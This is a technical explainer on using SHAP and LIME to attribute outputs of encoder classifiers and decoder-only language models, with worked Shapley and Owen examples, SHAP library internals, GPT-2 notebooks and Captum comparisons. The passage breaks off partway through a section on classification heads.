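# Using SHAP and LIME to explain decoder-only language models

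## How SHAP and LIME work, and why encoder classifiers suit them

SHAP and LIME explain individual outputs of machine-learning models. Their explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are computed after a trained model has produced its output, without changing the model. For text, both methods assign each word or word fragment a number, called an attribution, that shows how much it raised or lowered a chosen output score. They compute these attributions by removing parts of the text, running the model on what remains and measuring the change in the score.

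Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on a formula from game theory, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Neither method needs access to a model's inner workings, so in principle both apply to every language model. In practice, they are easy to apply to encoder models that sort text into a fixed set of classes. They suit decoder-only models that generate text, the kind behind today's chatbots, much less well, although the Python package that implements SHAP includes code for them too.

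### Tokens, encoders and decoders

A language model works on tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that turn each token into a list of numbers and update that list in each layer with information from other tokens. The mechanism is called attention, and a token "attends to" the tokens whose information updates its list.

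In an encoder model, every token can attend to every other token, whereas in a decoder-only model each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In the sentence "The film was not good", an encoder can use "good" to adjust its representation of "not". A decoder-only model cannot do this because "good" comes later, so it first combines the two words in its representation of "good". This restriction makes the model a text generator. It learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones, and it produces text by repeatedly appending its prediction.

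*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known encoder, whose smaller version had almost the same architecture as OpenAI's first GPT, apart from the attention pattern. BERT was also trained to fill in blanks, whereas GPT was trained to continue text. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) isolated these two differences by training pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same recipe. The encoders did better at classification and the decoders at generation. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a 400-million-parameter encoder beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder, even after the decoder had extra training at filling in blanks. Encoder classifiers also remain in heavy use, and *Seq vs Seq* cites 90 million downloads of BERT's base version in March 2025.

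### Shapley values

SHAP uses a formula from cooperative game theory that divides a payoff among players who earned it together. It treats the parts of the input as the players and the model's score as the payoff. Applying the formula requires a score for the input when only some of its parts are present. The value function, written v, supplies this score. For text, the usual value function masks the absent tokens by removing or replacing them, then runs the model and returns its score.

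That score is often in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is a probability. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of one half, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these invented scores for the class "positive" on the two-word text "not good":

| Words present | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
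| "not" | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "good" | 2 | 0.88 |
| "not good" | −1.5 | 0.18 |

How much each word contributes to the −1.5 depends on which word is added first. Adding "not" to an empty text lowers the score by 0.5, but adding it to "good" lowers the score by 3.5, from 2 to −1.5. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these two changes, −2.0. "Good" contributes +2 if it is added first and −1 if it is added after "not", so its Shapley value is +0.5.

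For a set N of n features, the general formula for feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

S runs over every subset of the other features, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in it. The difference in the large brackets is the marginal contribution of i, which is the score with S and i present minus the score with S alone. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, the fraction is one half for both subsets, as in the example. "Order" here means the order in which features are added, not their order in the text, so "good" is still the second word when it is added before "not".

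The two attributions, −2.0 and +0.5, sum to −1.5, which is the score of the full text minus the score of the empty one. This property, additivity, holds for every input and every value function, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. They also require that a feature missing from the input get zero, and that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation. They prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

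The theorem takes the value function as given, though. Hiding words in a different way produces a different table, and the formula divides those numbers just as exactly. A single number per word also doesn't show how the word's effect varies. In the example, "good" contributes either +2 or −1, and its attribution of +0.5 is the mean of these two opposite effects.

Two words have four subsets, but a text of 100 tokens has about 10^30, which is too many to evaluate, so any practical use of SHAP on text relies on approximation.

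### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME avoids the sum over subsets by fitting a simple model to a sample of altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the procedure for text as follows:

1. Represent the text as a list of its distinct words, each marked present or absent.
2. Make many altered copies by deleting random words. The number of words to keep is itself random, so some copies are nearly complete and others nearly empty.
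3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a proximity weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Select a limited number K of words and fit a linear function to the recorded probabilities by weighted least squares. The coefficients of the K words are the explanation.

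"Not good" has only four possible copies, so sampling is unnecessary and the fit can be done by hand. To keep the comparison simple, this example uses the log-odds from the table and halves the weight for each missing word, which gives 1 for the full text, ½ for each single word and ¼ for the empty text. The best linear fit then has a coefficient of −2.5 for "not", 0 for "good" and a constant of 1.33. Its score for the full text is −1.17, compared with the model's −1.5. Equal weights would give coefficients of −2.0 and +0.5, the same as the Shapley values, but with a constant of 0.75 and a fitted score of −0.75. The choice of weights therefore determines whether "good" gets any credit, and the fitted score differs from the model's output in both cases.

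Lundberg and Lee make this criticism in general form: LIME's weights are heuristic, and with them the regression does not recover Shapley values. Their remedy, KernelSHAP, keeps the regression and changes the weights. With M features, a copy that retains k of them gets the weight

$$\pi = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, so the linear function must match the model exactly on the empty and the full text. For "not good", this fixes the constant at 0 and makes the two coefficients sum to −1.5. The two single-word copies have equal weight, and the best-fitting coefficients under that constraint are −2.0 and +0.5, which are again the Shapley values. With four words, copies that keep one or three words get a weight of ¼ and copies that keep two get ⅛. KernelSHAP thus gives high weight to copies that are almost complete or almost empty, whereas LIME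 gives high weight only to those that are almost complete.

KernelSHAP is exact if its regression includes every subset. On longer texts it has to sample, as LIME does, and sampling adds noise. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME fairly robust to this noise because the proximity weights play down distant copies. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling step as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook, and Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, describe LIME's instability across repeated runs as documented. A user cannot tell from a single LIME run how stable its ranking of words is, even if the ranking looks clear.

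### A sentiment classifier in the SHAP library

SHAP's project page, at version 0.54.1 from October 2026, advertises specific support for language models and demonstrates it with sentiment analysis. A notebook in the library's documentation, *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, gives a longer example. It uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to label text as positive or negative. The inputs are the first 500 characters of film and television reviews.

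The first review complains of "cheap cardboard sets" and "stilted dialogues", yet the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.924 and "negative" 0.076. One line of code builds an explainer from the classifier, and another runs it on the review. The explanation starts from a base value of 0.437, the score for "positive" when the masker has hidden the whole text. The attributions add up to the remaining 0.487. By far the largest is +0.268 for one occurrence of "good", which appears in an aside about people who think *Babylon 5* is good science fiction. The explanation is useful here because it points to a probable cause of what looks like a misclassification.

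The notebook then repeats the exercise in log-odds, which changes the relative size of the contributions. On the probability scale, the phrase "painfully one-dimensional" gets −0.028, about a tenth of the size of the value for "good". In log-odds, its two halves together get −1.01, compared with +1.42 for "good". On this review, the change is big enough to alter what a reader would conclude. It happens partly because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. A rise in log-odds from 0 to 1 moves the probability by 0.23, while a rise from 2 to 3 moves it by only 0.07. The reason given in the notebook for the conversion is that attributions then "correctly sum up to the model output", which is a little misleading because Shapley values have that property on either scale.

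In this example, the library selects an explainer other than KernelSHAP. This explainer groups neighbouring tokens and then splits the groups further, which reduces the number of model runs. Because of the grouping, the tokens in some phrases share one value in the output.

The notebook also shows the masking step. An explainer needs a model and a masker, which SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* describes as the component that specifies how to hide portions of the input. SHAP's text masker has settings for the replacement token and for merging adjacent replacements into one. For "I like this movie.", the classifier's log-odds for "positive" are 5.16. They fall to 0.60 when the model's own mask token replaces "like" and "this", but only to 4.22 when a single "..." replaces both words. The two words therefore look nearly five times as important with the mask token as with "...",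 and the Shapley formula cannot determine which replacement is right.

### Testing attributions by deletion

An attribution can look sensible to a human and still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches the effect that each part of the input has on the model. The common test is to delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction gets worse.

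*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, defines two such measures. Comprehensiveness is the model's probability for its predicted class on the full text, minus its probability for that class after the top-ranked words are removed. A high value means the words mattered. Sufficiency is the probability on the full text minus the probability on the top-ranked words alone. Here a low value is good, because it means those words were enough to support the prediction.

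In the "not good" example, the model predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.82. An explanation that identifies "not" as the decisive word passes both tests. Removing "not" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.12, so comprehensiveness is 0.70. Keeping only "not" lowers it to 0.62, so sufficiency is 0.20. An explanation that identified "good" instead would do poorly on both tests, with a comprehensiveness of 0.20 and a sufficiency of 0.70.

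*ERASER* scores a full ranking of words by averaging over deletions of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. On film reviews, with a BERT-based classifier, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. Long clinical-trial articles did not fit into BERT, so they were run through an older type of network. There, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.006, practically the same as the −0.001 for random rankings. A more faithful ranking can also agree less with human judgment. On the film reviews, LIME had the best comprehensiveness of the three explanation methods tested, but its rankings agreed least with the passages that human annotators had marked.

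Deletion tests share a weakness with the methods they evaluate, because both run the model on altered text. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that altered inputs are often unlike the model's training data, and that models can stay highly confident when the shortened text is nonsense. A low comprehensiveness score may therefore mean that the explanation picked the wrong words, or that the model behaves oddly on fragments. The test also favours explanation methods that remove words the same way the test does. *ERASER* itself calls the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

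### What an encoder classifier supplies

SHAP and LIME, as described above, need only a score for each altered copy of a text and do not examine the model's internal representations. The last token of a decoder-only model attends to the entire text, so deleting any word can affect the score even though attention runs one way. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, argues that attribution suits encoder models particularly well because training them to fill in blanks using context from both sides gives them stable internal representations. It links the difficulty with decoder-only models to generation from left-hand context. These differences explain at most part of why SHAP and LIME suit encoder classifiers, whose advantages are more mundane.

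An encoder classifier has a fixed set of output scores. Devlin and colleagues turn BERT into a classifier by adding a single layer that converts the final representation of a special token at the start of the input into K numbers, one for each label, and then into K probabilities. Every altered copy of the input that SHAP or LIME makes is scored on the same K labels, so a label's scores before and after a deletion can be compared directly. A generative decoder-only model instead gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every step of an answer, so the user must first decide which number to explain.

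An encoder like BERT also has a mask token, which SHAP can use to stand in for a removed word. The token appeared often in pretraining, the long first phase of training on unlabelled text. Devlin and colleagues selected 15 percent of tokens for prediction and replaced four fifths of those with the mask token, so roughly one token in eight was masked. Weller and colleagues used a rate of 30 percent for most of their encoders' training. The fit is imperfect because, as Devlin and colleagues acknowledged, the mask token does not appear in fine-tuning, the later phase in which the model learns its labels. SHAP also needs scores for copies of the text that are mostly or entirely masked, well beyond either pretraining rate. A typical generative decoder-only model has no mask token because it is trained to continue ordinary text without gaps.

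Finally, scoring an altered copy takes one pass through a fairly small network, which returns the scores for all the classes at once. In the sentiment notebook, the SHAP library explained 20 reviews in about two and a half minutes on an Apple computer. Ribeiro and colleagues found that LIME's running time depends mainly on the model being explained. With 5,000 altered copies, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds to explain on a laptop, while an image-recognition network took around ten minutes per prediction. A generative decoder-only model needs a pass for every token it writes, so if each altered prompt requires a new 200-token answer, 1,000 altered prompts take about 200,000 passes.

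## The SHAP library on GPT-2 and newer models

The SHAP library avoids most of that computation by having the model generate its answer only once, then measuring how probable that same answer is after each altered prompt. The library supports decoder-only models, and its documentation has worked examples with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. However, the automatic setup works only for models the library recognises. The attributions also explain only the probability of that one answer, not what else the model might have written.

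### What the explainer does with a language model

The call has the same form as for a classifier: `shap.Explainer(model, tokenizer)`, where the tokenizer is the program that cuts text into the model's tokens. In a version of SHAP's *_explainer.py* from before release 0.47.0 (March 2025), the call sets off the following steps for a decoder-only model:

1. A function named `is_transformers_lm` tests whether the model is a language model from Transformers, the software library in which Hugging Face publishes most open models.
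2. If the test succeeds, the SHAP library builds a text masker that replaces hidden tokens with "..." and merges adjacent replacements into one.
3. A wrapper class, `TeacherForcing`, goes around the model and turns its output into log-odds for a given text.
4. A second wrapper goes around the masker and attaches the text to be explained, called the target, to every masked prompt. Unless the user supplies a target, the model generates one from the full prompt.
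5. The library chooses an algorithm. Because the text masker comes with a grouping of the tokens, the automatic choice is the partition algorithm, which the sentiment classifier also used.

According to SHAP's current documentation, which still describes the main components, `TeacherForcing` handles both decoder-only models and encoder-decoder models, the two-part transformers common in translation and summarisation. If a function returns only text, `TeacherForcing` can approximate the log-odds with a separate text-similarity model, as SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* demonstrates on summaries.

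Teacher forcing means feeding the model a fixed output text and reading the probability it gives each token of that text. Let the target consist of tokens y₁ to y_T, and let S be the set of prompt tokens that remain visible. The score for target token t is then

$$v_t(S)=\log\frac{p_t(S)}{1-p_t(S)},\qquad p_t(S)=P(y_t\mid x_S,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where x_S is the prompt with everything outside S masked. Each target token has its own value function, so the explanation is a table with one attribution for every pair of prompt token and target token. In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, Christoph Molnar gives the example of the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens. An answer of six tokens produces 48 attributions.

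Computing the table takes only one pass per altered prompt. The target is already known and each position depends only on earlier ones, so a decoder-only model can compute all the probabilities p_t together. With 1,000 altered prompts and a 200-token answer, this reduces the work from about 200,000 passes to about 1,200, with 200 to write the answer and 1,000 to score it.

The drawback of this saving is that the earlier target tokens in the formula, y₁ to y_{t−1}, remain in the model's input even when the whole prompt is masked. If an answer takes a city's name from the prompt and uses it in its first and third sentences, the model can predict the second mention from the first, so the prompt gets little credit for the second. Attributions for late tokens therefore tend to understate how much the whole answer depends on the prompt.

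Users can also choose the target. SHAP's text-generation class accepts one target sentence per prompt, and in the older code users can pass the targets to the explainer as a second list of texts. This lets them ask why a model gives a particular probability to a sentence it didn't generate.

### Owen values and the evaluation budget

Exact Shapley values require a model run for every subset of the prompt tokens. The partition algorithm needs far fewer because it gives up some of those subsets. It splits the prompt into two groups of neighbouring tokens and keeps splitting each group until only single tokens remain. Take a group A and its sibling B, the other half of the same split, and let C be the tokens outside both groups that are currently visible. The credit for A is

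$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(C\cup A)-v(C)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(C\cup A\cup B)-v(C\cup B)\bigr]$$

This is A's Shapley value in a game with two players, A and B. The algorithm then runs the same calculation twice inside A, once with B hidden and once with B visible, and gives each result half the weight.

SHAP calls the results Owen values, after a variant of the Shapley value in which players belong to coalitions. *Simple California Demo 2.0*, in SHAP's documentation, adds that recursive Owen values, for groups nested inside groups, are sometimes called Winter values.

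Suppose a prompt contains the words "New York mayor", and a certain output token gains 3 in log-odds only when all three words are visible. Each word's Shapley value is 1. If the algorithm groups "New" with "York", it produces Owen values instead: 1.5 for "mayor" and 1.5 for the pair, split into 0.75 each for "New" and "York". "Mayor" then looks twice as important as "York", although the gain depends equally on both. But the phrase "New York" gets the same total as it would as a single feature, which is the property that SHAP's documentation advertises. Which result is preferable depends on whether the reader thinks of "New York" as one thing or two. In a linear model, where words don't interact, Owen and Shapley values are identical.

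Four tokens are enough to show where the saving comes from. With the groups {a, b} and {c, d}, the algorithm runs the model on 12 of the 16 subsets. It skips only the four that contain exactly one token from each pair, such as {a, c}. The share it skips grows quickly with length. SHAP's *Exact explainer* gives the growth as M² for Owen values on a balanced tree of M features, against 2^M for Shapley values. Counting the runs in the recursion gives (2M² + 4)/3 when M is a power of two:

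| Prompt tokens | Model runs, Owen values | Model runs, exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 684 | about 4.3 billion |
| 128 | 10,924 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

These figures assume that every split halves a group. A tree that splits off one token at a time loses the benefit, because each further level doubles the number of contexts in which the algorithm must examine a group.

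In an older version of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the algorithm stops after 500 model runs by default, and even a balanced tree exceeds that limit somewhere between 16 and 32 tokens. The algorithm splits the groups with the largest effects first, and for generated text it measures a group by its largest effect on any single target token. When it reaches the limit, it divides the remaining credit of each unsplit group among that group's tokens. Most prompts to current chatbots are longer than 32 tokens, so a user who keeps the default will often get phrase-level attributions displayed as token-level ones. Raising `max_evals` fixes this but increases computation proportionally.

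The `fixed_context` setting reduces the number of model runs by testing each group of tokens only with its sibling group hidden, or only with the sibling visible. A 32-token prompt then takes 64 runs. The resulting attributions reflect one context, whereas the full method averages over two.

One advantage of the partition algorithm over LIME and sampled KernelSHAP is that it doesn't draw random subsets, so a second run on the same prompt and target gives the same numbers unless ties change the order of splitting. The target may still differ between runs, as it does in the GPT-2 example.

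### GPT-2 as the worked case

The documentation's GPT-2 notebook needs some manual preparation before the explainer works as intended. A user's report on GitHub reproduces the code for the prompt "I enjoy walking with my cute dog". It sets `model.config.is_decoder` to true, which marks GPT-2 as a decoder, and fills in an entry named `task_specific_params` with instructions for text generation:

| Setting | Value | Effect on the generated target |
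|---|---|---|
| `do_sample` | True | draws each token at random according to its probability |
| `max_length` | 50 | stops at 50 tokens, including the prompt |
| `temperature` | 0.7 | makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones rarer |
| `top_k` | 50 | allows only the 50 likeliest tokens at each step |
| `no_repeat_ngram_size` | 2 | forbids any pair of adjacent tokens from appearing twice |

With these settings, two runs can produce different continuations, so the explanations can be of different texts. The settings affect only how GPT-2 generates the target. To score it, `TeacherForcing` converts the model's raw outputs directly into probabilities and then log-odds, without applying the temperature or the limit to 50 tokens. The probabilities in the explanation therefore aren't the ones used to sample the text. This difference is harmless if the user wants to know what raised a token's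 score inside the model.

The second half of the SHAP notebook, *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs*, replaces the generated target with a sentence written by the user. The prompts follow the pattern "I know many people who are Russian." with eight different nationalities, and the target is always "They love their vodka!" For each prompt, the explainer calculates which words raise or lower the log-odds of "vodka". The base value, the log-odds with the whole prompt masked, is always −9.297 (a probability of about one in 11,000) because the masked prompts are identical. For the Russian prompt, the attributions of the prompt tokens sum to about 2.38, which brings the log-odds to −6.915, up to rounding. The additivity from the sentiment example therefore also holds for each token of a target text.

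| Nationality in the prompt | Its attribution for "vodka" | Log-odds of "vodka", full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | +2.648 | −6.915 |
| Italian | +0.779 | −9.343 |
| German | +0.726 | −9.481 |
| Greek | +0.162 | −9.937 |
| Spanish | −0.028 | −10.247 |
| Indian | −0.666 | −11.163 |
| Australian | −0.393 | −11.193 |
| American | −0.519 | −11.330 |

The notebook concludes with a joke about Russians and vodka, and the association in GPT-2 is clear enough, but the probabilities are small. Even after the Russian prompt, the probability of "vodka" is only about one in a thousand. The first word of the target, "They", has a probability below two in ten thousand after every prompt. GPT-2 would almost never write this sentence by itself, so the experiment measures a latent association and provides little evidence about the model's usual output.

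The first and last rows also show that comparing attributions across prompts can be misleading. The two prompts differ in a single word, and the log-odds of "vodka" differ by 4.41, but the attributions of the nationality words differ by only 3.17. The other 1.25 comes from words that are the same in both prompts, such as "are", which gets −0.164 next to "Russian" and −0.514 next to "American". SHAP divides the effect of word combinations among the words involved, so changing one word changes its neighbours' attributions too. Someone who wants to know the effect of swapping "American" for "Russian" should compare the two final scores instead of the attributions.

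### Treating next tokens as classes

The library has a simpler tool, `TopKLM`, for explaining a single next token. It finds the k most likely tokens after the full prompt, then measures the log-odds of those same tokens on every masked prompt. By default, k is 10, and users can substitute a function that picks other tokens. The output resembles that of a classifier with k classes, and the model doesn't generate any text.

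SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* explains GPT-2's next-token predictions, with k = 100, for the prompt "In a shocking finding, scientists discovered a herd of unicorns living in a". The most likely next token is "cave", followed by "forest" and "small". With the prompt masked, the log-odds of "cave" are −12.574, a probability of about three in a million. The full prompt raises them to −2.915, or 5 percent. Of the total rise of 9.66, the last "a" accounts for 4.80 and the "in" before it for 2.87. The two tokens that make up "unicorns" together add 1.20, and "scientists" lowers the log-odds slightly.

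Almost four fifths of the explanation therefore goes to "in a", the words that make any noun for a place plausible. This correctly explains why "cave" is likelier here than after a bare "...", but it is probably not what a reader wanted to know. The same run can be used to explain something more interesting, which is why GPT-2 gives "cave" a higher probability than "forest". Shapley and Owen values are additive across scores, so subtracting each word's attribution for "forest" from its attribution for "cave" exactly explains the difference between the two log-odds, provided the algorithm made the same splits for both. The attributions for words such as "in" and "a", which make both nouns likelier, should then largely cancel out.

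The 100 "classes" also include tokens that a human wouldn't choose, such as a quotation mark, the fragments "subter", "c" and "sw", and both "new" and "New". A fragment such as "c" can begin many words, so its attribution isn't specific to any one of them. `TopKLM` is most useful when the answer the user cares about begins with a distinctive token. `TeacherForcing` is better for an answer of several tokens.

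### When the library doesn't recognise a model

The automatic setup for a newer decoder-only model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, depends first on whether `is_transformers_lm` returns true for the model. If it does, SHAP handles the model the same way as GPT-2. A user can check this beforehand by importing the function from `shap.utils.transformers` and calling it on the loaded model.

If SHAP's recognition test returns false, the older code continues without a clear error message. It leaves the model unwrapped, builds an ordinary text masker and selects the partition algorithm as usual, because a PyTorch model is callable like a function. The masker is almost the same as it would be for a recognized model, since SHAP's text masker uses "..." whenever a tokenizer has no mask token. But when the explainer runs the model, it passes masked strings to a network that expects lists of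 token numbers, and it has no target text whose log-odds it could measure. This will probably cause an error deep inside the model's own code that doesn't mention the recognition test.

The GitHub report fits this pattern, although the model that failed was an encoder. The user had built a custom classifier on SqueezeBERT, a small relative of BERT, and passed it to `shap.Explainer` with a tokenizer, just as the GPT-2 code does. This raised an error because the call to the model's `forward()` function was missing a required argument named "mask". The explainer had called the network directly, without the preparation it gives recognised models. The same mistake is possible with either architecture, so this kind of error isn't evidence that SHAP can't explain decoder-only models.

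Hugging Face pipelines, which bundle a model with its tokenizer, follow a similar rule. If the model inside a pipeline passes the test, the explainer takes it out and applies `TeacherForcing`. Otherwise it uses a different wrapper, which according to SHAP converts a pipeline's lists of dictionaries into numerical arrays. A user of SHAP 0.44.1 reported in *SHAP Implementation In BERT*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, that passing in a pipeline that labels individual tokens raised a `KeyError` for "label". Presumably the wrapper requires the single label that a text classifier returns, and the pipeline's output didn't contain one. A text-generation pipeline with an unrecognised model would have a similar problem, since it returns text instead of labels and scores.

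Users can fix this by wrapping the model themselves. The explainer accepts a `TeacherForcing` or `TopKLM` object built around a model, as in the notebook's vodka example, and the recognition test then no longer decides which wrapper to use. The model must still be compatible with the wrapper's code for preparing inputs and reading outputs, where newer models have caused trouble in the past.

### Confirmed faults and the release record

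Klitzke, in *Explaining LLMs for RAG and Summarization*, reports that SHAP's text examples failed on newer models because the library "did not support the embedding layers", which turn each token into its first list of numbers. That explanation doesn't seem to fit the method described above, which involves changing the text and measuring the output probabilities without accessing the embedding layer. Klitzke may have used one of SHAP's gradient-based explainers or misread an error message. The report doesn't include the model's name, the library version or the error, so the cause of the failure is unclear.

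The project's own list of repairs is firmer evidence. Between versions 0.44.0 and 0.52.0, SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) contain only a few entries with a bearing on language models:

| Version | Date | Relevant entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45.0 | March 2024 | fixed text masking with certain tokenizers |
| 0.45.1 | May 2024 | fixed text generation with Falcon |
| 0.47.0 | March 2025 | "Fix transformers" |
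| 0.48.0 | June 2025 | added a coalition explainer and Winter values |
| 0.50.0 | November 2025 | forced the numbers of classifier labels to be integers |
| 0.52.0 | May 2026 | corrected the colours in text plots |

The entries for 0.45.0 and 0.45.1 confirm that the library had faults with some tokenizers and with Falcon, a family of decoder-only models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Anyone who ran into them may have had more success with a later version. The entry for 0.47.0 is too short to show which models that release affected.

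From mid-2025 on, the release note entries concern classification, display and the library's general code. The coalition explainer lets users define their own groups of features, which might suit the sections of a long prompt, but the notes don't link it to text generation. Falcon is the only decoder-only model named in these two years of release notes. Llama and Qwen may still work, because a model that needs no special treatment never needs an entry. The lack of other names does suggest that the maintainers were focused on other work, and much of the 2026 work went into tree-based models and the build system. By October 2026 the library had reached version 0.54.1.

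SHAP has limited support for decoder-only models. The library has working code for them, and some of its faults have been fixed, but its examples use a model from 2019. Users of current models have to test compatibility and often have to choose the wrapper, the target and the budget by hand.

### Captum and other libraries for generative models

Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch models that Meta started, has a separate interface for generative language models. Its tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* uses the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 (2023). The user supplies a prompt and a fixed target text, as with `TeacherForcing`. The main difference is that Captum lets the user decide what counts as a feature. One input type treats every token as a feature, and another takes a template in which only the marked slots can change.

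Molnar describes an example in which the place name "Palm Coast", three tokens long, is a single feature. With tokens grouped this way, a 60-token prompt with five slots has only 2^5 = 32 subsets, so exact Shapley values take 32 runs and need no sampling or nested groups. The fixed part of the template is never masked, which also preserves the special markers that separate a user's message from a chat model's reply. The attributions then measure only how much each slot matters given the rest of the prompt, so an instruction in the fixed part gets no credit even if it determines the answer.

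Slots also allow more natural masking, because Captum can fill them with alternatives that the user supplies, such as other towns in place of "Palm Coast". Molnar points out that this avoids implausible sentences but changes the interpretation. The attribution now measures the effect of naming this town instead of another, so a town that influences the answer as much as its replacements do will get a value near zero.

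Captum scores a target by its log-probability, whereas SHAP uses log-odds. For rare tokens the two are nearly equal, but they behave differently when a user wants one number for a whole answer. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$\log P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A prompt segment's log-probability attributions for the individual tokens therefore add up to its attribution for the complete answer. Log-odds don't add up this way, so summing a row of SHAP's table doesn't give the segment's effect on the log-odds of the complete answer.

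Captum's language-model interface uses KernelSHAP, LIME and simple ablation, which removes one feature at a time, as well as gradient-based methods. Captum can therefore apply LIME to decoder-only models too, using the log-probability of a fixed text in place of a class probability.

A gradient measures how fast a score changes when an input number changes slightly. Tokens can't change slightly, so gradient methods work on the token embeddings. Integrated gradients, one of the methods available in Captum, moves from a neutral baseline x′ to the real embeddings x in small steps and adds up the gradients on the way. For input number i and score F, the attribution is

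$$IG_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of all the numbers in its embedding, and the attributions of all tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′). Shapley values have the same additivity.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can agree exactly, as they do in the "not good" example from the previous section. Let a and b stand for the presence of "not" and "good", each running from 0 to 1. The formula −0.5a + 2b − 3ab reproduces all four scores in the table. Integrating its gradients along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the Shapley values, −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". But a real transformer doesn't follow such a simple formula between the endpoints, and a halfway embedding doesn't correspond to any text the model was trained on. Integrated gradients avoid masked sentences, but they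 still depend on a baseline and on how the model behaves with unnatural inputs.

Gradient methods are fast on long prompts because one gradient calculation covers all the tokens at once. The amount of computation depends on the number of steps along the path, which doesn't have to grow with the number of subsets. The drawback is that they need more memory. The computer calculates a gradient by working backwards through the network, and it normally keeps every layer's intermediate results until it has finished. Perturbation methods such as SHAP and LIME can discard those results immediately.

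At the usual 16 bits each, 7 billion weights occupy 14 gigabytes, more than the limit of about 10 gigabytes per graphics card that the Captum tutorial sets. The tutorial therefore loads Llama 2 with 4 bits per weight, which reduces the weights to about 3.5 gigabytes. Compression slightly alters the model's outputs, so the explanation strictly applies to the compressed model. Compression also doesn't shrink the intermediate results as much. Klitzke tried both of Captum's approaches and found that the perturbation method was too slow and the gradient method ran out of graphics memory. Compression and rented cloud machines helped only partly. This is one user's experience with unspecified models and texts, but one would expect both problems from the arithmetic.

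Inseq, a library built specifically for explaining text generation, recognises a model by checking which of Hugging Face's general loading classes it belongs to, so a new architecture that loads in the standard way doesn't need its own entry. Inseq has a separate class for decoder-only models and can also load compressed models. Users can supply the function whose value the attributions should explain at each generation step, whereas SHAP's wrapper fixes the score as log-odds. Interpreto, a newer library for Hugging Face text models, covers both classification and generation and includes perturbation-based and gradient-based attribution.

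Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. A company that offers a model only through an API may return token probabilities, which are enough for SHAP or LIME, but it doesn't return gradients. Some APIs don't return probabilities either. Molnar gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples, and notes that others return them only for the few most likely tokens. Masking part of the prompt can then push a target token out of the returned list, which makes a fixed target difficult to score.

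## Decoder-only models used as classifiers: Progressive Inference and TabSHAP

Users need a fixed target text only to explain free text. Many decoder-only models are used for classification, such as sorting reviews by sentiment or loan applications by risk. Their output is a fixed set of class scores, as with BERT, so SHAP and LIME need little adaptation. Users can get these scores by training a new output layer, or by prompting the model for a label and comparing the probabilities of the possible label tokens.

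### Classification heads and label tokens

A decoder-only model normally ends in a layer that turns each token's final representation into scores for the whole vocabulary. A classification head replaces this layer with a much smaller one that has one output per class. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, call a head trained on the last token the most widespread approach to text classification with decoder-only transformers. *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) gives the formula for models such as Llama 3:

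$$\mathbf z = W\mathbf h$$

Here **h** is the final representation of the last token, W is a learned matrix and **z** contains the K class scores. The head uses the last token, not the first as in BERT, because only the last one attends to the whole text.

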